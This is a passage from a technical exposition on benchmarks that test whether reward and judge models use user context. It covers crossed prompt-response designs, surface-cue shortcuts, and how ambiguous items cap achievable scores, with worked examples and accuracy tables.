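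In a later test, GPT-4 Turbo matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time, less often than Llama 3 70B Instruct (79.6%) and the specially trained Mistral model (80.3%). GPT-4 Turbo had made the labels by comparing both responses and writing out its reasoning, but in the test it rated each response alone, without reasoning. The disagreement may come from this change of method or from pairs where the profile didn't determine which response was better.

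Because a profile applies to many requests, its preferences may happen to match what a scorer already favors. The trained Mistral model agreed with the labels for Profile 2, a user who likes precise and direct answers, 91.8% of the time, its best result for any profile. But it agreed 78.0% of the time even without seeing the profile. For Profile 3, a creative user, seeing the profile raised agreement from 31.3% to 81.5%, a far larger change despite the lower final score. A designer who wants to know whether a scorer used the profile should therefore compare its results with and without the profile.

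A designer can also replace the description with examples of what the user chose before. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profile from 2 past choices, the trained Mistral model averaged 63.7% across the five users, compared with 52.8% with no profile. With 32 past choices it reached 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it achieved with the full profiles. This form of context requires inferring the user's tastes from the choices and then applying them to the new request, and an error in either step can produce the wrong answer.

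In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) put a similar description in the system message, the standing instruction a chat model receives before the user's request. Each message is tailored to a particular request, unlike RPR's profiles. For each of about 66,000 requests, GPT-4 Turbo produced three sets of preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. It then turned each set into a system message and wrote a matching response.

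In one illustrated example, a user wants a Python function that compares the lengths of two strings. The system message tells the assistant to act as a Python mentor for people who know basic programming, to show several ways of solving a problem, and to respect a code of ethics. The response offers a one-line function and a longer version that reports which string is longer. The request for several solutions visibly affects the response, but the code of ethics does not, because comparing two strings raises hardly any ethical issues. The code therefore could not help a scorer choose between responses.

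Lee and colleagues built a smaller test set in the same way and had human annotators check it. Pitis and colleagues then turned it into 918 comparisons by pairing responses to the same request. Llama 3 70B Instruct picked the intended response in 68.7% of them and GPT-4 Turbo in 64.0%, both well below their results on RPR's scenarios. Pitis and colleagues suggest that the construction may explain the lower scores, because Lee and colleagues never intended the responses to be compared with each other. A response written for a different message can still satisfy the mentor message.

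### Keeping the preference and changing the situation

In PairPref, the context determines whether the scorer should act on a known preference. In the noodle-restaurant item, the user finds anything less than mouth-numbing "not worth ordering" and asks "What should I order?" The context is either that "nobody else is sharing from my bowl" or that the person sharing it "has been hiccuping after the table sauce".

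The two situations are otherwise nearly identical, including the restaurant and the evening the user has cleared. Nobody says the companion dislikes spicy food. A scorer has to connect the hiccups with the sauce, conclude that the sauce was too hot for this person, and notice that they will be eating the same dish. It then has to decide that the companion's comfort outweighs the user's taste, which is as much a judgment about manners as an inference from the text.

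GPT-5.5 was instructed to write situations with circumstances that affect the decision, without telling the assistant to follow or ignore the preference. A program screened out explicit cues. Lu and colleagues then used another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to check that changing the situation changed whether the preference should apply, and that a reader would have to make a reasonable inference to see why. It also checked that the user could still get what they preferred in the situation meant to allow it.

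The eight categories of situation include companions, time limits, physical state and the person who will benefit from the recommendation. They don't all require the same kind of reasoning. In another item, someone who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market counter with a wristband that has either plenty of credit or just enough for the self-serve urn. With the lower credit, they can't afford the coffee they prefer, so the scorer needs to recognize a practical limit, whereas the diner with the hiccuping companion could still order the hottest dish but chooses not to.

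The situation also comes earlier than it does in RPR or RMGAP. The model receives the preference in a list with 15 other memories, then the situation, then up to five unrelated exchanges, and finally the request. It can therefore make an error by overlooking the situation as well as by misjudging what it implies.

Lu and colleagues tested eight models released by 2026. Claude Opus 5 chose the preference-following reply in 76.4% of the situations that called for following the preference and in 11.5% of those that called for setting it aside. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 71.2% and 14.7%. Six of the eight models, including Astra, stayed within about 12 points of Claude Opus 5 on both measures, but Grok 4.6 chose the preference-following reply in 57.4% of the situations that called for setting the preference aside. Most current models can thus respond to implied changes of circumstances,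 though they still miss a substantial share of them.

Models were less likely to pick the preference-following reply when the prompt included a situation meant to leave the preference in force. Without any situation, five of the models picked that reply 84% to 90% of the time. With a situation that supported the preference, each of the five picked it 11 to 14 percentage points less often. One possible reason is that about half of these situations contain a distractor, an extra detail that should not change the answer. Another is that some of the preference-following replies are unsuitable. In a sample of 200 pairs, some with revised situations, two annotators both accepted the preference-following reply in only 157 of the supporting situations.

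More direct instructions had mixed effects. In one condition, Lu and colleagues told the models that a preference can be true of the user without applying to the current task. Claude Opus 5 then followed the preference in only 3.6% of the situations that called for setting it aside, but it also followed the preference less often where it did apply, down from 76.4% to 67.6%. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 65 to 64 percentage points. For Grok 4.6, the gap grew from 18 to 31 points. The instruction helped Grok distinguish the two kinds of situation, but mostly made Claude Opus 5 less likely to use preferences at all.

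### How much the prompt should give away

Pitis and colleagues' context decomposition bound separates errors in guessing the context from errors in judging responses within it. The version given earlier covers a single known context, but the general version allows for several possible ones, as when a request might come from a nutrition student or a business student.

Let $z$ stand for a possible context of request $x$, and let $\Delta_z$ be the true difference in utility between two responses in that context. Let $p_z$ be the true probability of that context. The scorer estimates both quantities, as $\hat\Delta_z$ and $\hat p_z$. The difference for the request as a whole, $\Delta$, is the average of the $\Delta_z$ weighted by their probabilities, and the scorer's $\hat\Delta$ is the same average of its own estimates. Each context contributes an error with two parts:

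$$p_z\,\Delta_z - \hat p_z\,\hat\Delta_z = p_z\,(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z) + \hat\Delta_z\,(p_z - \hat p_z).$$

The size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes, so adding up the contexts gives

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\leq\; \sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - \hat p_z|.$$

The sum containing $|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z|$ measures how badly the scorer judges the responses when it is given the context. The other sum measures how badly it infers the context, and an error there matters more when the context strongly affects the verdict.

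A scorer can choose wrongly through bad inference alone. Take the earlier 60/40 case, in which each group favors its own response by 2 points and A leads by 0.4 on average, and suppose the larger group are nutrition students. A scorer that knows these utilities perfectly but believes only 30% are nutrition students estimates

$$0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times (-2) = -0.8$$

and picks B. Its total error is 1.2 points, all of it from inferring the context. If the prompt says that the user is a nutrition student and the scorer understands this, the error disappears.

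The derivation assumes that a scorer's output breaks down into beliefs about contexts and judgments within them. Reward models don't explicitly learn this breakdown, so the two errors can't be measured directly in a model. RPR allows a rough estimate because it uses the same responses with both criteria and scenarios. Llama 3 70B Instruct disagrees with the answer key on 7.5% of pairs when given the criterion, which leaves little to infer, and on 18.9% when given a scenario. The 11.4-point difference plausibly measures how much error inference adds, though not exactly, because two errors can cancel out in a particular pair.

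If a prompt contains only the request, there is no added context to infer, so all of the error comes from judging the responses. At the other extreme, the context could read "The preferred response is [y]." Judging would then be trivial, but a model that had to infer this context from the request would in effect have to write the best response itself.

That last kind of context makes a prompt useless for a benchmark. It removes all ambiguity, so the intended response meets the working definition of a uniquely appropriate response. But a scorer could choose it by matching the text in the brackets, without understanding anything about the user. A prompt that asks for a "conversational tone" has a milder form of the same problem. The designer has to give enough information for a careful reader to identify the right response, while leaving the scorer something to infer.

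Pitis and colleagues conjecture that inference gets gradually harder as judging gets easier, and cite the decline in accuracy from criteria to scenarios to profiles as partial support. Every model lost accuracy when scenarios replaced criteria, but the evidence for a further decline from scenarios to profiles is weaker. GPT-4 Turbo lost only 1 point, and Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 1.4. The profile results also use a different answer key, so some of the change may come from the labels.

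### Starting from the preference or from the responses

The order in which a designer creates the parts of an item affects which flaws it can have. Lee and colleagues start with the preferences and write a response for each, without comparing it to the others. Their messages can therefore describe a coherent person with several tastes, but nothing ensures that the responses differ on any of those tastes. Agreement on their paired responses is low, as you would expect if some pairs have no clear winner.

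A writer who starts from finished responses can more easily find a real difference between them, because it is visible in the text. RMGAP's prompt about penalties and jurisdictions uses a topic that only one response covers, although the style profile never mentioned penalties. But the writer may invent a user who wants an accidental feature of the text. The resulting request can also be one that few people would make, since it is written to justify a response rather than to represent what users want.

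RPR combines both directions. Its criteria came before the responses, which keeps the preference reasonable, and its scenarios came afterwards, so scenarios that did not separate the responses could be discarded. About 32,000 pairs remained after filtering with criteria, but only 11,167 remained once each pair also needed two acceptable scenarios. If the two scenarios in a pair failed independently and nothing else removed pairs, roughly 59% of individual scenarios passed. Describing a believable person who would care about a criterion is apparently much harder than stating the criterion.

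## Reusing the same responses under different prompts, and the clues that remain

A scorer can pick the right response without using the prompt if that response is also the longest or the most polished. Designers can prevent this by reusing the same responses under several prompts, with each response right under exactly one of them. In this crossed design, a scorer that ignores the prompts scores at chance, regardless of which response features it favors. A scorer that uses the prompts can still do well without understanding the user if it relies on clues that link a prompt to its right response, such as shared words.

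### Why ignoring the prompt earns only a chance score

A prompt-blind scorer ranks the responses the same way under every prompt. Suppose an item has $K$ responses and $K$ prompts, each response is the intended one for exactly one prompt, and no two responses get the same score. The scorer then ranks the same response first every time, but that response is the intended one for only one prompt. The scorer's best-of-N accuracy, the share of prompts for which the intended response scores highest, is therefore exactly $1/K$.

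Pairwise accuracy takes one more step. Number the scorer's ranking from 1 at the top to $K$ at the bottom. The response at rank $r$ scores above $K-r$ others, so it wins $K-r$ comparisons under its own prompt. Each response has its turn as the intended one, so the total number of wins is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{K}(K-r) = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}.$$

Each of the $K$ prompts has $K-1$ comparisons, for a total of $K(K-1)$, and the scorer gets exactly half of them right. With four responses, it gets 3, 2, 1 and 0 right on the four prompts, or 6 out of 12.

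This holds whatever the scorer bases its choices on, and it holds for each item separately, so it doesn't depend on averaging across the benchmark. Always picking the longer response matched 62.2% of the majority choices in AlpacaEval's data, but in a crossed design the same rule would score exactly 50%.

In RMGAP, the intended response must score strictly higher to win, so a scorer that produces many ties can fall below chance. If a program breaks ties at random, the score is 50% only on average. A judge model that sees all the responses together may also favor one position, so designers need to shuffle the order.

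A scorer can be affected by the prompt and still score at chance. RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model Zhou and Li tested, reached 50.01% pairwise accuracy and 25.15% best-of-N accuracy on RMGAP, almost exactly what a prompt-blind scorer would get. But a prompt-blind scorer would also rank the responses identically under every paraphrase of a prompt, and none of the 24 models did so in more than 60.4% of cases. RM-Mistral-7B therefore responds to the wording of the prompts, but not in a way that helps it find the intended response.

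RMGAP and RPR are fully crossed, meaning that each response is the right answer under exactly one prompt. RMGAP has four responses and four prompts, and RPR has two of each. PairPref is partly crossed, because its off-task reply is never right and two replies are acceptable when the user's preference should give way. A scorer that ignores the situation chooses the same reply in both situations, so it can be right in at most one.

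### Older tests with the same structure

The crossed design is much older than reward models. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Both versions offer the same two answers and each answer is right once, so a program that always chooses the councilmen scores 50%. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed a test made up of such pairs in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

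"The Winograd Schema Challenge" also warns that some pairs are too easy. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", the last word could be "carcinogenic" instead. Pills can't be pregnant and women aren't carcinogenic, so a program can tell from that word alone whether "they" means the women or the pills. Making each answer correct in one version of the sentence does not help, because the clue changes whenever the answer does.

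Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to existing test sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small edits to test examples, usually so that the right answer changed. A model that relies on a pattern the edit didn't change will give the same answer as before. Across ten datasets, models often did considerably worse on the edited examples than on the originals.

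Making only small edits to the prompt has an advantage over reusing the answers alone, because it leaves few differences that could serve as clues. PairPref comes closest to doing this, since its two situations share most of their wording. RMGAP's four prompts differ in vocabulary, length and tone as well as in what the user needs, so a scorer has many more clues to use.

### What scorers do without the context

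Removing the context from a crossed benchmark makes every scorer prompt-blind, which is why the nine models Pitis and colleagues tested on RPR scored close to 50% without a criterion (49.4% to 52.3%).

The proof predicts that a prompt-blind scorer tested on both contexts of every pair will score exactly 50%. UltraRM scored 52.3%, and ties are unlikely to explain the difference because it is a scalar reward model whose scores rarely coincide. If the researchers tested each of the 1,000 pairs with only one of its two contexts, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and 52.3% would be consistent with chance. Prompt-blind scorers would then still score near 50%, but only on average.

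Preference Bench is not crossed, and a judge can score well on it without seeing the criterion. Prometheus-2, a judge model trained to apply written criteria, picked the marked response 95.1% of the time with the criterion and 95.0% without it. On RPR it reached 79.9% with the criterion and 50.3% without, so it does use criteria, but much less reliably than a reader might conclude from the 95.1% alone. Familiarity may explain part of the 95.0%, because the model's training data came from the same source as the test.

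A benchmark can also reuse its responses without balancing them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested reward models on simulated users who choose between the same kinds of responses by different standards. In one dataset, UF-P-2, some users favor helpfulness and others favor honesty. A small reward model with no information about the user scored 49.9% on it. The same model scored 58.4% on UF-P-4, which adds users who favor truthfulness and users who favor instruction following.

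Majorities probably explain the difference. When two users disagree about a pair, each response is right once. When four users judge the same pair, three may prefer the same response, and a scorer that has learned to predict the majority's choice gets 75% on that pair without knowing who is asking. Reusing responses therefore guarantees a chance score only if each response is right equally often.

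### Contexts that should change the answer

A crossed benchmark shows whether context helps a scorer, but not how firmly the scorer holds to its usual preferences, because those cancel out. The requests for nonsense and for bad examples do measure it, because Pitis and colleagues added these criteria to pairs from uncrossed datasets, where the usual choice is known. The figures show how often several scorers still agreed with the original choice on Preference Bench:

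| Scorer | No criterion | Nonsense and random ratings | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 7B | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Mistral RM 7B | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral RM trained on RPR | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.6% | 28.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

The request for bad examples is the clearer test. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 30.9%, whereas reversing all its usual choices would have lowered it to 14.6%. None of the other scorers completely reversed its choices either.

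The nonsense criterion is harder to interpret. Random ratings would give 50%, but under the criterion, responses should also make no sense, and a scorer that followed this part would favor the worse response. That may be why Llama 3 70B Instruct fell to 28.9%, which is far from 50% but little evidence that it ignored the context. GPT-4 Turbo's 49.3% could come from giving both responses the same low rating, since a program broke ties at random.

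Training on RPR made Mistral RM much more responsive to both criteria, even though RPR's construction rules out artificial requests like these. The effect was weaker on 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot replies. The request for bad examples lowered the trained model's agreement with the human choice there from 77.2% to 51.8%, which means the model mostly stopped favoring the better reply but did not learn to favor the worse one.

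Wang and colleagues ran a reversal test on a different kind of context, a user's past choices. Their reward models learn about a user from four past comparisons, each with one response labeled chosen and the other rejected, and then score two new responses. They swapped the labels on some of the past comparisons without changing any text. They kept a swapped history only if every simulated user whose preferences fit it would reverse the original choice between the two new responses. A model that had learned the user's taste from the history should therefore change its answer.

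On average, the models changed only 14.05% of the answers that had been correct before the swap. The test covered three datasets and two small models (about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters). Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. For the smaller model, it raised the share of changed answers from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4.

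Wang and colleagues argue that the models use the histories but not the labels. They point out that adding histories raised the smaller model's accuracy on its UF-P-2 training data from 48% to 97%, and suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as recognizing which questions the user had asked before. But on new UF-P-2 questions, the same model reached only 53.3%, barely above chance, so many of its "correct" answers before the swap were probably lucky. The models may have used the histories to memorize training examples and learned almost nothing about users' tastes.

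The same researchers built a method that writes the chosen and rejected labels directly into a small part of the model's weights. It changed 77.8% of initially correct answers after the swap. That figure partly results from the method's design, because they prove that, in a simplified version of the model, reversing every label exactly reverses the method's adjustment to the scores. Its 75.4% accuracy on new UF-P-2 questions is better evidence that the labels carry information the original models did not use.

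These models are far smaller than current judge models, so the 14% is weak evidence of how the larger models would behave. But the test shows that higher accuracy with added context does not establish that a scorer has understood the preference in that context.

### Clues that link a prompt to its response

Some algebra shows what crossing removes. Let $s(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ under prompt $x$, and take responses A and B with their prompts $x_A$ and $x_B$. A scorer that is right under both prompts must satisfy

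$$[\,s(x_A,A)-s(x_A,B)\,] + [\,s(x_B,B)-s(x_B,A)\,] > 0.$$

If the scorer gives A the same bonus for length or fluency under every prompt, that bonus is added in one bracket and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. The sum is positive only if the prompt affects how the scorer compares the two responses. But it can be positive whether the scorer inferred what a nutrition student needs or only matched the word "nutritional" in the prompt to the same word in one of the essays.

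A surface cue is a feature like this, which points to the intended response without the scorer having to understand the preference. The pineapple item from RPR contains many. In the table below, each number is a count of the different nouns, verbs and adjectives that a context shares with an essay, leaving out "pineapple" and "pizza", which appear in both essays:

| Context | Nutritional essay | Economic essay |
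|---|---|---|
| Criterion about nutrition and history | 2 | 0 |
| Criterion about economic impact | 0 | 3 |
| Scenario about the nutrition class | 3 | 1 |
| Scenario about the business competition | 4 | 9 |

Choosing the essay that shares more words with the prompt gives the right answer all four times. Even the business scenario shares "economic", "industry" and "impact" with the economic essay. If many items are like this one, word matching could explain part of the small Gemma model's success on the scenarios after training.

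Shared words are not necessarily a flaw. An essay about economics will use economic vocabulary, and noticing that vocabulary is part of understanding what the essay offers. But a scorer that only counts words can get the same score as one that understands the request.

The same count works less well on RMGAP's armed-robbery item. Here the words "armed" and "robbery" are left out:

| Prompt written for | Terse legal response | Long casual response | Short casual response | Long formal response |
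|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse legal response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long casual response | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Short casual response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long formal response | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Counting matching words selects the intended response when it is one of the two long texts, but not when it is one of the two short ones. Its best-of-N accuracy on this item is therefore 50%, compared with 25% for a prompt-blind scorer. Longer responses have an advantage because they contain more words that might match. RMGAP's responses also cover roughly the same content, so fewer topic words distinguish them.

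Formality is a more useful clue for this item. The prompts for the two formal responses use words such as "terminology" and "jurisdictions", while the prompt for the short casual response opens with "Hey". People who write casually may well prefer casual answers, so formality is sometimes a fair guide to the preference. But a scorer could match formal prompts with formal responses while ignoring the scenarios invented for the prompts, and without knowing anything about court documents or teenagers.

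A single clue of this kind can produce a high score. Suppose a scorer can tell only whether the intended response is one of the two formal ones or one of the two casual ones. It puts the correct two on top and ranks them in a fixed order. When its top choice is the intended response, it wins all three comparisons, and when the other one is, it wins two. It therefore gets

$$\frac{3+2}{6} = 83.3\%$$

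pairwise accuracy and 50% best-of-N accuracy. The best reward model that Zhou and Li tested reached 70.0% and 49.2%.

But that model probably used more than that one clue. A scorer using only that clue and recognizing the right half 80% of the time would match the model's 70.0% pairwise accuracy but reach only 40% best-of-N accuracy. The model's extra 9 points suggest that it can tell apart some responses of similar formality, though perhaps through other surface cues.

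Length can be a clue to the right response. RMGAP's most verbose responses are about twice as long as its tersest, so a scorer that detects a request for detail can often find the right response by measuring length. Length also varies with structure, from 684 tokens for fragmented responses to 909 for rigorous ones. It helps little with formality, since casual responses average 835 tokens and highly formal ones 795.

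Balancing only one part of each item can leave clues in another part, as happened in an earlier dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers read a sentence and wrote a new one for each of the three answers, so the original sentence alone gives no clue to the answer. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple text classifier could identify the answer from the new sentence alone about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Workers often used words such as "nobody" and "no" when writing contradictions, and the classifier had learned patterns like these.

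### Baselines that would reveal the clues

The way to find out how far surface cues go is to build simple scorers that use nothing else and report their results. For a crossed benchmark, useful ones include:

- a word-overlap rule, which picks the response that shares the most words with the prompt, with an adjustment for length
- a length rule, which picks a long response when the prompt asks for detail and a short one when it asks for brevity
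- a register rule, which matches prompts and responses on features such as contractions and average word length
- a small classifier that combines these features, trained on some of the items and tested on the rest

The length rule has to depend on the prompt, because the proof already shows that always choosing the longest response gives a best-of-N accuracy of $1/K$, so testing that rule would be uninformative. The classifier matters because several weak clues can combine into a strong one. In the armed-robbery item, for example, register narrows the candidates to two, and a phrase such as "just the basics" singles out one of them.

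None of these rules appears in the main results of the three benchmarks. Pitis and colleagues report scores obtained without the context, which rule out shortcuts that ignore the prompt but not shortcuts based on shared words. Zhou and Li publish average lengths for every style level, but not how accurate a length rule would be. Lu and colleagues filter PairPref's replies for length and repeated wording and remove situations that openly signal the right decision, but they don't test whether one can still identify the right reply with simple rules.

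A designer can keep a benchmark even if a baseline does well on it. Gururangan and colleagues separated out the examples that their classifier got wrong and found that full models did much worse on those than on the rest. A preference benchmark could also report a separate score for items where word overlap points to the wrong response. A scorer that uses the scenario should still do well on these items, while one that matches words should fall below chance.

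### Screening out replies that win by default

Some contrastive tests can be solved from only part of the input. Several image benchmarks, for example, ask a model to choose between a correct caption and one with a detail changed. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh et al., 2023) showed that text-only models could outperform leading vision-language models on such tests. Many of the altered captions were implausible or badly worded, so a model could reject them without seeing the image. These benchmarks were not crossed, because no image made the altered caption right. The researchers used a language model to write more natural alternatives, then filtered the examples so that plausibility and grammar no longer favored the correct caption.

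Lu and colleagues screened PairPref for a similar problem. They gave the model Qwen3.6 Flash the request and the four replies in random order, but not the user's preference or either situation, and asked it to pick the most appropriate reply. They ran this three times per item and excluded the item if the model chose the preference-following reply more than once. The model never chose that reply in 1,056 of the 1,227 remaining items and chose it once in the other 171.

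Three trials make for a rough filter. If the model would choose the preference-following reply with probability $q$ each time, the item survives with probability

$$(1-q)^3 + 3q(1-q)^2.$$

An item on which the model favors that reply half the time still has a 50% chance of passing the filter. The low count among surviving items suggests that few are this bad, but Lu and colleagues note that these figures describe the filter and are not an independent test. The screening also relies on a single model. Another model might favor the preference-following reply much more strongly, which would be easy to check by running one on the surviving items.

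The screening also covers only one of the four replies. An item stays in if the model chooses the mild beef noodle soup all three times. But that reply is acceptable when the user shares the bowl with someone who has hiccups, so a scorer that knows nothing about the user or the situation would be right in that case. The filter may favor such items, because an item is least likely to be excluded when one of the other replies is the obvious choice.

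A further test by Lu and colleagues suggests that these defaults are strong. They removed the user's remembered preferences but kept the situation, the request and the replies. In situations that called for setting the preference aside, the five models tested then wrongly chose the preference-following reply only 2.2% to 2.9% of the time, compared with 15% to 23% when the memories were present. Much of the difficulty of these PairPref situations therefore comes from having to ignore a preference that the model has just read.

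In situations that supported the preference, the same models still chose the preference-following reply 30% to 40% of the time without being shown the preference. The difference between the two rates, which Lu and colleagues call selectivity, was 28 to 37 points, compared with 54 to 58 points when the models had the full input. More than half of the selectivity therefore remained without the preference. One explanation is that the situation itself contains clues to the answer. For example, someone who has cleared the evening and isn't sharing the bowl may seem readier for an extremely hot dish, whatever their usual tastes.

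Removing the situation instead reduced selectivity to between −0.7 and 1.4 points. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' choices depend on the situation, but the result follows largely from the design. Without the situation, both sides of a pair contain the same preference, request and replies. They differ only in the unrelated exchanges and in the order of the memories and replies, so any scorer unaffected by those details would have a selectivity near zero. The control is useful mainly for checking whether those details affect the models, and it shows that their effects are small.

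The two controls differ because PairPref varies the situation but not the preference. It uses the same replies in two situations, so a scorer that ignores the situation can't succeed. But it doesn't test opposite preferences in the same situation, so a scorer that ignores the preference can still choose correctly in both situations. A designer could close this gap by adding a second user who dislikes spicy food. The hottest dish is wrong for that user when they eat alone, so a scorer that recommends it to everyone who eats alone will be right for only one of the two users.

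## Prompts that leave more than one response acceptable

Crossing the prompts with the responses prevents a scorer that ignores the prompt from doing well, but it doesn't guarantee that each prompt makes exactly one response right. An item is ambiguous if careful readers could defend more than one candidate, or none. The answer key still marks one response as right, so even a perfect judge will miss some of these items. The score doesn't show how many errors come from ambiguous items and how many from the model.

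### Why a prompt fails to settle the choice

Often the candidates differ in a way that matters to the user, but the prompt doesn't show which the user would prefer. In one of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues collected, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a 356-word discussion of the factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. The question doesn't show how much the user wants to read. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, more than any other cause.

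RMGAP's request for a legal definition of armed robbery has a milder form of this problem. The word "definition" is the only clue that the user wants the shorter of the two formal responses, and neither paraphrase of the prompt adds another.

A prompt can also contain cues that favor different responses. In RMGAP's prompt about the safety workshop, the teenage audience favors a casual response, while the question about consequences favors the long formal one. One paraphrase worsens the conflict by asking for "the possible legal and personal consequences".

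Readers sometimes imagine different users. One HelpSteer2 prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response describes the server in the first person as robust and scalable. The other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Someone who wants role play might enjoy the description, while someone who wants to practice database commands needs the command prompt. Each may find the request clear and never notice the other interpretation. Zhang and colleagues found competing interpretations of the task in 20% of the MultiPref disagreements and 22% of those in HelpSteer2. Their categories of disagreement overlap, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labeled the same examples independently.

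In other items, no candidate fits the prompt well. RMGAP's generators answered the original request before the tailored prompts existed, so a tailored prompt can include requirements that no response meets. For example, the last armed-robbery prompt requests a legal analysis that explains the severe penalties across jurisdictions. The intended response says only that classification and penalties vary by jurisdiction, without comparing any, so it probably wouldn't satisfy a lawyer who had asked for this analysis.

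### The best candidate may still be inadequate

The intended response to that prompt isn't an appropriate answer to the request, but it is still the best of the four, so the answer key is defensible as a ranking. A ranking is enough for a system that must pick one of several drafts, but not for one that decides whether a draft is appropriate to send.

Some judge models assess whether each response is appropriate, even when the benchmark scores how they rank the responses. In one method that Zhou and Li tested, a model outputs "YES" or "NO" to indicate whether a response addresses the query "directly and comprehensively", and its log-probability for "YES" becomes the score. For the request about jurisdictions, "NO" is a reasonable verdict on all four responses, so a model could judge every response correctly and still fail the item if it doesn't assign the highest probability of "YES" to the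 intended one.

The working definition of a uniquely appropriate response has the same gap, since it requires a margin over the other candidates but no minimum quality. A designer could add the condition

$$u(i,y^*) \geq q$$

under nearly every intent the prompt allows, where $q$ is the lowest utility a user would accept. The armed-robbery analysis would probably fail this test, while the two essays about pineapple might pass or fail depending on whether the user insists on five paragraphs.

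### What ambiguous items cost

Suppose a share $a$ of the items each have $m$ equally good candidates, one of which the key marks as right. A perfect judge gets all the clear items right. On the ambiguous ones it has no reason to prefer any of the $m$ candidates, so it picks the marked one with probability $1/m$. Its expected best-of-N accuracy is

$$(1-a) + \frac{a}{m}.$$

If a fifth of the items have two equally good candidates, the ceiling is $0.8 + 0.1 = 90\%$.

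This assumes that the judge must choose one response. A reward model can give both responses the same score, which is correct when they are equally good. But RMGAP counts ties as failures, so a model that does this would fail every ambiguous item and score at most $1-a$, or 80%.

Pairwise accuracy makes the problem less visible. If two of four candidates are equally good, the intended response still beats the two worse ones and wins the remaining comparison half the time. A perfect judge therefore averages 2.5 correct comparisons out of 3 on these items, and its expected accuracy across the whole benchmark is 96.7%.

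A model can exceed the ceiling if its preferences match those of whoever made the answer key. The crossed design should cancel the effect of such preferences, but it does so reliably only if the prompts are equally vague. RMGAP's prompt for the terse legal response barely indicates a length, while the prompt for the long formal response specifies a "detailed" analysis. A judge that favors short texts by default can get both right, while one that favors long texts will probably get only the second right, even if it interprets both prompts equally well.

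A low score can therefore come from the model or from the items. If the model's accuracy on clear items is $p$ and it chooses at random among equally good candidates, its expected score is $p(1-a) + a/m$. With two equally good candidates per ambiguous item, each row below produces a score of 70%:

| Share of ambiguous items | Accuracy on clear items |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 83% |
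| 60% | 100% |

A designer can't tell from the score alone which row is correct. The designer needs separate evidence about the items, such as how often people who haven't seen the key choose the same response.

A rough calculation suggests that ambiguity does not fully explain the low scores on RMGAP. The best model gets about 30% of the pairwise comparisons wrong. A perfect judge would get that many wrong only if, on average, 2.8 of the four responses were equally good for each prompt. The armed-robbery prompts leave at most two serious candidates each. If that item is typical, the models are making many errors of their own, although wrong answer keys could also account for some of the losses.

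Ambiguous items affect comparisons between models less than they affect the scores themselves. If a fraction $a$ of the items is ambiguous and two judges break ties at random, the expected difference between their scores is multiplied by $1-a$, but their order stays the same. With a fifth of the items ambiguous, a 10-point difference on clear items becomes 8 points overall. The order can change if the judges have different default preferences.

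### Scores on responses that nobody meant to compare

Pitis and colleagues built Multifaceted Bench from Lee and colleagues' system messages, pairing responses that nobody had designed to contrast with each other. The Mistral model trained on RPR scored highest on it, at 78.7%, compared with 98.5% on RPR's criteria and 96.2% on its scenarios.

If the model gets 96.2% of clear items right and half of the ambiguous ones, the ceiling formula implies that about 38% of the comparisons would have to be ambiguous for ambiguity alone to explain this gap. But the model had trained on examples from both RPR sets and none from Multifaceted Bench, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar material.

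Models without that training also did worse on Multifaceted Bench than on RPR's scenarios. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from 81.1% to 68.7%, which gives an ambiguous share of 40% by the same calculation. The judge model Prometheus-2 fell from 67.5% to 64.4%, which gives 18%. If ambiguity alone explained the gap, these estimates should be similar. Sampling error accounts for some of the spread, but the system messages may also be harder to apply than the scenarios, to a degree that varies by model. The results are consistent with construction mattering, but they don't show how much of the difference it causes.

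### How often ordinary requests leave the answer open

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, sampled 3,580 requests from five datasets that researchers use to test language models. GPT-4o sorted them into types, and a request could belong to more than one:

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |
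| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous in meaning | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |

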